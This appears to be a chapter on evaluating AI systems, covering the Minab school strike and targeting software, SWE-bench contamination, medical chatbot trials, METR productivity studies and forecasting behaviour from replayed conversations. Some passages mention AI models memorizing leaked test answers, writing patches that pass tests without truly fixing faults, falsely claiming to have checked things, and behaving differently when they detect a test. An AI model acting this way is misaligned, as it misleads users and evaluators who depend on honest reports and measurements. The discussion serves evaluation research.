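The age of the images may not have been the main problem, because that label may have been even more out of date. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Other satellite images had shown a football pitch at the site a year earlier. If so, even the old imagery probably contained signs of a school, though newer images might have prompted someone to question the label.

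Faster software would have delivered the same wrong record sooner, but it could have helped indirectly by freeing people to check targets. If a fresh check takes an analyst two hours, twenty analysts working 12 hours a day for three days could check 360 targets out of 1,000. If software takes over the analysts' clerical work, commanders can use the extra hours to check the other 640 or to add more targets. An error like Minab becomes less likely only if they use the hours for checks.

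Several people reviewed the target, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. But reviewers who all rely on the same database entry do not make independent mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, and five reviewers each missed 20% of wrong records, all five would miss only about one wrong record in 3,000. When the shared entry lists a school as an IRGC naval facility, a lawyer can correctly judge that such a facility is a lawful target and still approve an attack on the school.

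### What officials told Bloomberg about the inquiry

Bloomberg's September 2026 account relies on officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry, who described outdated intelligence and imagery, too little time, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. The Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, and talks with Iran collapsed shortly before it began. Planners therefore had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.

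Civilian-harm teams help commanders plan strikes and make sure that targets are military (Michigan Public, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut these teams by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. A former Pentagon official quoted in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* called the strike a natural result of such changes, but current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented it. Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a few days, but they might have picked out the ones nearest to homes and schools.

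Officials also said that some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence for targeting, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes the software, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for supplying the data or finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no indication of a software error.

Such a misunderstanding can be dangerous even if the software works as designed. Suppose reviewers believe that it has already removed 95% of the 20 outdated targets in the earlier example. They would expect only one error in 1,000 targets, so spending two hours checking each one would seem a poor use of time. But if the software doesn't check for outdated targets, all 20 errors remain. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

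No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to rank targets in the campaign, but it is not publicly known what either program did with the school. No learned model is known to have made a wrong prediction about it. As in the parcel firm's case, the data lacked a fact that determined the right answer, but here that fact was in another government system.

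CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried warnings that old records needed checking, and that commanders set the warnings aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence for the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which is sensible because a missile launcher can move overnight. But this left fixed sites such as this one largely unchecked.

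These accounts are compatible if the warnings were in the databases and some staff expected Maven to run a further check. If most records are old, most of them carry a warning about age, so the warning does little to single out the school. But seeing so many warnings does give a commander reason to have the whole list checked.

### Who or what was to blame

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who blamed people for missing changes in satellite images and failing to add public information about the school to the database. Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Lieutenant General Karen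 Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, has said that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately be held responsible for a lethal strike.

Other critics focus more on the pace of the campaign and how readily people defer to software. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that precise coordinates and fluent recommendations encourage operators to trust a system too much. The Pentagon now requires its forces to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release, while Hegseth has cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half. This is a serious criticism of how the Pentagon adopts AI, but not direct evidence about Minab.

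Haste is an incomplete explanation, because the record had been wrong for about a decade and several reviews in quieter years had not corrected it. More time before the strike would have helped only if someone had used it to question the label. But haste did matter if, as CNN's sources say, commanders saw that the information was old and decided not to wait.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran judged the conduct of the United States rather than the software. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission described the school as clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the failure to update and verify the intelligence went beyond negligence,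 because the United States attacked while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Whether commanders saw and dismissed warnings matters a great deal under that reasoning.

The mission also says that the United States had inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This claim does not appear in accounts of Bloomberg's report. Both accounts may be true, because a planner could have combined a new report about a commander with an old label for the building. The White House rejected the mission's findings, which are not a court's verdict. The mission's report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protesters.

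The Pentagon has not published its findings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. By early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the need to examine failures going back years had caused further delay. President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In November the Pentagon still declined to comment because the investigation was continuing, so most of what is publicly known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials.

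### Would newer images have been enough?

Semafor's claim that AI could have caught the mistake is partly testable. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) includes a test in which general-purpose AI models marked military targets in real satellite images of the area around the school. The images were from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall between the school and the base, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. A model counted as marking the school if it drew a box covering the building or placed a point within its outline.

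Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69%, more often than any other model. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that OpenAI's models did not mark it in these trials, but that three of them marked it 9, 11 and 13 times when the researchers worded the task differently. The 95% interval for Claude's rate is roughly 51% to 82%. A model that did not mark the school in 32 trials could still have a true rate as high as 9%. These margins apply only to repeated trials with the same wording at this school, and a model might do much better or worse at another.

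The scores also do not show why a model marked the building or left it unmarked. A loose box around the base could cover the school even if the model had not singled it out. A model that marks very few buildings will usually leave the school unmarked without having recognised it as a school.

Vals AI did not assess general targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real American military work. The test left out legal checks and human oversight, and the researchers had no access to the government versions of the models. The results do not show that any of the tested models contributed to the strike.

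Anthropic said that the uses in the report are "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who attempt them. It said that the evaluation measured Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real operation. It also said that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The company was developing further safeguards before the report came out.

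The result weakens the idea that up-to-date images alone would have prevented the strike. The American analyst noticed the change in 2019 from visible features of the site, but one of the leading models usually marked the school even with the wall in view. A viewer has to infer what people do inside a building from the walls and roofs visible from above, but in this case the information was on the school's website.

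The Decoder reports that some targeting experts therefore want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. Suppose such a check flags 15 of the 20 outdated records in the earlier example and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. Analysts would then examine 64 targets, which would take 128 hours at two hours each, compared with 2,000 hours for the whole list. The check would miss the other five outdated records, and staff who treated the lack of a flag as proof that a target was military would be making the same mistake as those who expected Maven to find old intelligence.

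## Language models: examination scores and results in use

A *language model* learns to predict the next piece of text in documents from much of the public internet, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or writes code. Zech and colleagues could list every X-ray that their networks had learned from, but the general-purpose models that Vals AI tested on images of the Minab school learned from far more material than anyone could read. This makes it hard to tell which questions are new to a language model.

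Searching the training data for a question's exact wording misses translations, paraphrases and discussions of the answer. Developers can instead test models only on questions written after training ended. That rules out leaked answers, but a newly reported bug may be a mistake that programmers have already fixed and discussed online thousands of times. Testing CLIP on sketches of dogs presents the same difficulty, because it had probably seen similar sketches in training.

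### Leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

The questions and answers from a public test can end up on web pages that later models learn from, so the test is no longer held out, even if nobody meant to cheat. Suppose a model solves 60% of unfamiliar problems and 95% of those whose answers it has seen. If a fifth of the test has leaked into its training data, it scores 67%. A later model with the same skill scores 81% if three-fifths of the test has leaked into its training data.

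SWE-bench Verified is a programming test with 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem includes a description of a bug that programmers have already fixed and the code from before the fix. The model writes a *patch*, a set of code changes, without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests check that the patch fixes the bug, and others check that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

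Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required an arbitrary detail that the problem description never mentions, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for work outside the description, as in one problem that describes a single fault but has tests for three.

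That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score that could be expected from skill alone.

A model can still pass a flawed problem if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact problem details for some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification code. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers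 during the questioning, another model checked whether it had revealed too much in the strongest cases.

The audit proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but it does not estimate how many points this added to their scores. Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of tuning had inflated ImageNet scores, but the classifiers they tested had not trained on the test images. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page for tracking results.

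OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which could reflect greater skill, exposure to the tasks, or both. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. Private tasks written by experts are less likely to leak, but they cost much more to write and mark.

### Medical advice in the Oxford trial

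An examination question can be new to a model and still not test what matters in use. Salisbury (2026) notes in *AI medical chatbots* that ChatGPT has scored more than 95% on the American medical licensing examination. An examination question supplies the relevant facts, but a person asking a chatbot about a headache has to decide which facts to mention.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) tested how well chatbots help people judge medical problems. The study had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom and used ten written scenarios, each describing a common medical situation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the second group used a search engine, according to Science News'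 *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Participants then said what might be wrong and where they would seek help. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The figures below come from Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using a model | At most 34.5 | About 43 |
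| People using other sources | 47 | About 43 |

People using a chatbot named a relevant medical condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone, and at least 12 points less often than people without a chatbot. The chatbot made no difference when people chose between self-care, a family doctor, the emergency department and an ambulance.

For a conversation to succeed, the person must mention the important symptoms, the model must name the condition, and the person must recognise that suggestion as correct. If each step independently succeeded 70% of the time, all three would succeed only about 34% of the time. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information.

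Developers commonly replace the human participants with a second language model that plays the patient. Salisbury notes that chatbots reach the correct diagnosis much more often with these simulated patients. Bean and colleagues conclude that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict the difficulties that arise with real users. Chatbots probably do better with a simulated patient because it has the whole scenario in front of it and reports the symptoms fully and clearly. It may also repeat the chatbot's best suggestion more reliably than a confused person would. Because simulated patients leave out less than real users do, the simulation is wrong about the part of the task that causes the failures, as with Habitat's sliding robots.

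The trial also differs from real use because the participants were acting out a scenario. Someone who is actually ill can notice a new symptom or answer a question that the scenario does not cover, but may also be frightened or in pain.

### Newer medical models

The three models date from 2024, and later ones do much better on written conversations. HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, with answers graded against doctors' judgments. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 32% on it and the later o3 scored 60%. But the user's messages in such a test are already written, so the scores do not measure any change in what people say or in what they do with the advice.

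Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article by researchers from the Oxford trial, says that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. One newer system is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, with 16 versions of each, for a total of 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough. No patients took part, so the result is evidence about the model alone. It concerns the choice of care, where the 2024 models were also weak.

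A test of models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4 at Mass General Brigham, the American hospital group, helps to explain why language models have produced both strong and weak results. All the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had complete information, but failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* quotes the lead author, Arya Rao, as saying that the models struggle at the start of a case, "when there isn't much information". Models usually have little information at the start of a conversation with a member of the public.

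A newer trial with human users could settle more questions than any of these tests. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, led by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva, which lists clinical trials, it compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone, and with doctors. Because all three comparisons are in one study, any gap between the model's score and its users' score would be easy to see.

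### Experienced programmers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a similar comparison for software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, which took about two hours each. For each task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025. The measure was

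$$S=\frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time without AI}]}-1.$$

The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, while economics experts predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). After the study, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They misjudged the effect of AI even though the times they forecast for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

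Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. A benchmark score doesn't measure the time a person spends checking output or what that person could have done unaided.

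Other experiments had found time savings, such as 56% and 21%, on tasks that the researchers set. One task was to write a simple web server, which closely resembles code that probably appears many times in the models' training data. Field studies found 14% to 51% more output, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes, and a developer can produce more of these without getting more done. The METR trial avoids this problem because the developers defined each task before the coin toss. Becker and colleagues caution that its result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI can help more.

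Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened the work by 18% for ten of the original developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the newcomers (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made developers more selective.

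Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 10% on each of 60 tasks and by 70% on each of 40 others, and all 100 would take equally long without it. The average saving is 34%. If the developers withhold 20 of the 40 high-saving tasks from the experiment, it measures 25%. If they withhold all 40, it measures 10%. The remaining tasks are still assigned at random, but they no longer represent the developers' work.

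Surveys avoid the refusals, but respondents may be mistaken about how much AI helps them. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The later evidence suggests a real speedup, but its size is still uncertain.

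### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified also leaves out the next stage of the work, in which a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this stage. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, because reviewers disagree about style and detail, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

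After this correction, the models still scored 24 points lower on average when maintainers judged the patches than when automated tests did. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not really fix the fault. Automated tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, which excludes most of these problems.

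The reviewers lacked the usual automated checks, so their task was not quite realistic. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct patches, whereas METR's study found that maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests. METR also checked patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing and counted defects in their tests, and a model can write a bad patch for a problem whose tests are also defective. The two kinds of error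 do not reliably cancel out, so a score of 80% does not mean that a model can fix 80% of a project's faults.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

These results do not prove that language models can only repeat what they have seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether they can learn something new. Its interactive games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%, but later ones have done far better.

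A score on such games depends partly on the *harness*, the program that shows the model the state of the game, carries out its moves and manages the record of past moves. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and 95% on the same day with a harness its developer designed to manage a long history. The 35-point difference comes from the change of harness, not progress over time, and only the 60% score can be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness.

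The higher score would still suggest that most of the model's failures on the standard harness came from how it kept track of what had happened rather than from an inability to discover the rules. A company that uses the model can also choose its harness, so 95% might be the better guide to what the model can do with the right support.

High scores on unfamiliar games are evidence that these systems can sometimes succeed when the rules are new to them, but weaker evidence that they can handle novelty outside games. The foundation does not make the test games fully public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions, but developers have known the format since March and could train models on similar games. Games also give feedback on every move, and a bad move harms nobody. In the Oxford trial, the chatbot received no sign that the user had forgotten to mention a stiff neck. A model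 that learns very well from feedback could still fail in situations like this, where it gets none.

### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

Companies that run chatbots can forecast how a new model will behave after release by using records of what users really ask, which most examiners lack. The developer takes a sample of past conversations, removes personal details and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and a grading program flags unwanted behaviour, such as a claim to have checked something it never checked. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and it is less likely to detect one built from real conversations than one built from invented ones.

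If the grader flags 30 of 10,000 replies, the forecast is 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 0.4%. If it flags none, the formula for test miles applies, and the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 bad replies daily. The method is much better at forecasting common faults than rare and serious ones.

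Mistakes by the grader matter most when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a grader that catches 90% of bad replies but also flags 0.2% of good ones will flag about 29 replies in 10,000, only 9 of them bad. The forecast would be nearly three times the true rate. Grading the old model's replies in the same way helps, because the same false alarms affect both models, so the developer can at least forecast whether the rate will rise or fall.

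The old conversations come from people using the old model, and they will ask for more when the new one can do more. Some participants in METR's second experiment said they attempted different kinds of tasks once they had AI agents, programs that carry out long jobs by themselves. The developer can give more weight to a use that has become more common, but can't do this for a use that is absent from the records. Agent sessions are also harder to replay than chats because the files and websites the agents acted on have since changed, so the developer has to simulate them.

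Replaying a conversation also keeps the user's messages the same. A developer could use the Oxford participants' conversations to test how a newer model answers an incomplete description of symptoms. But if the new model asked about a stiff neck, the replay would contain no answer from the participant.

To measure the accuracy of these forecasts, a developer has to record them before release and then compare them with the rates in new conversations. A forecast of 0.3% followed by an actual rate of 0.6% is wrong by a factor of two, which may be accurate enough to decide whether a fault needs work before release. One accurate forecast is weak evidence that others will be accurate, just as nine policies were too few to validate a robot simulator. The comparison has to cover many behaviours and several releases, including some where users changed what they asked for.
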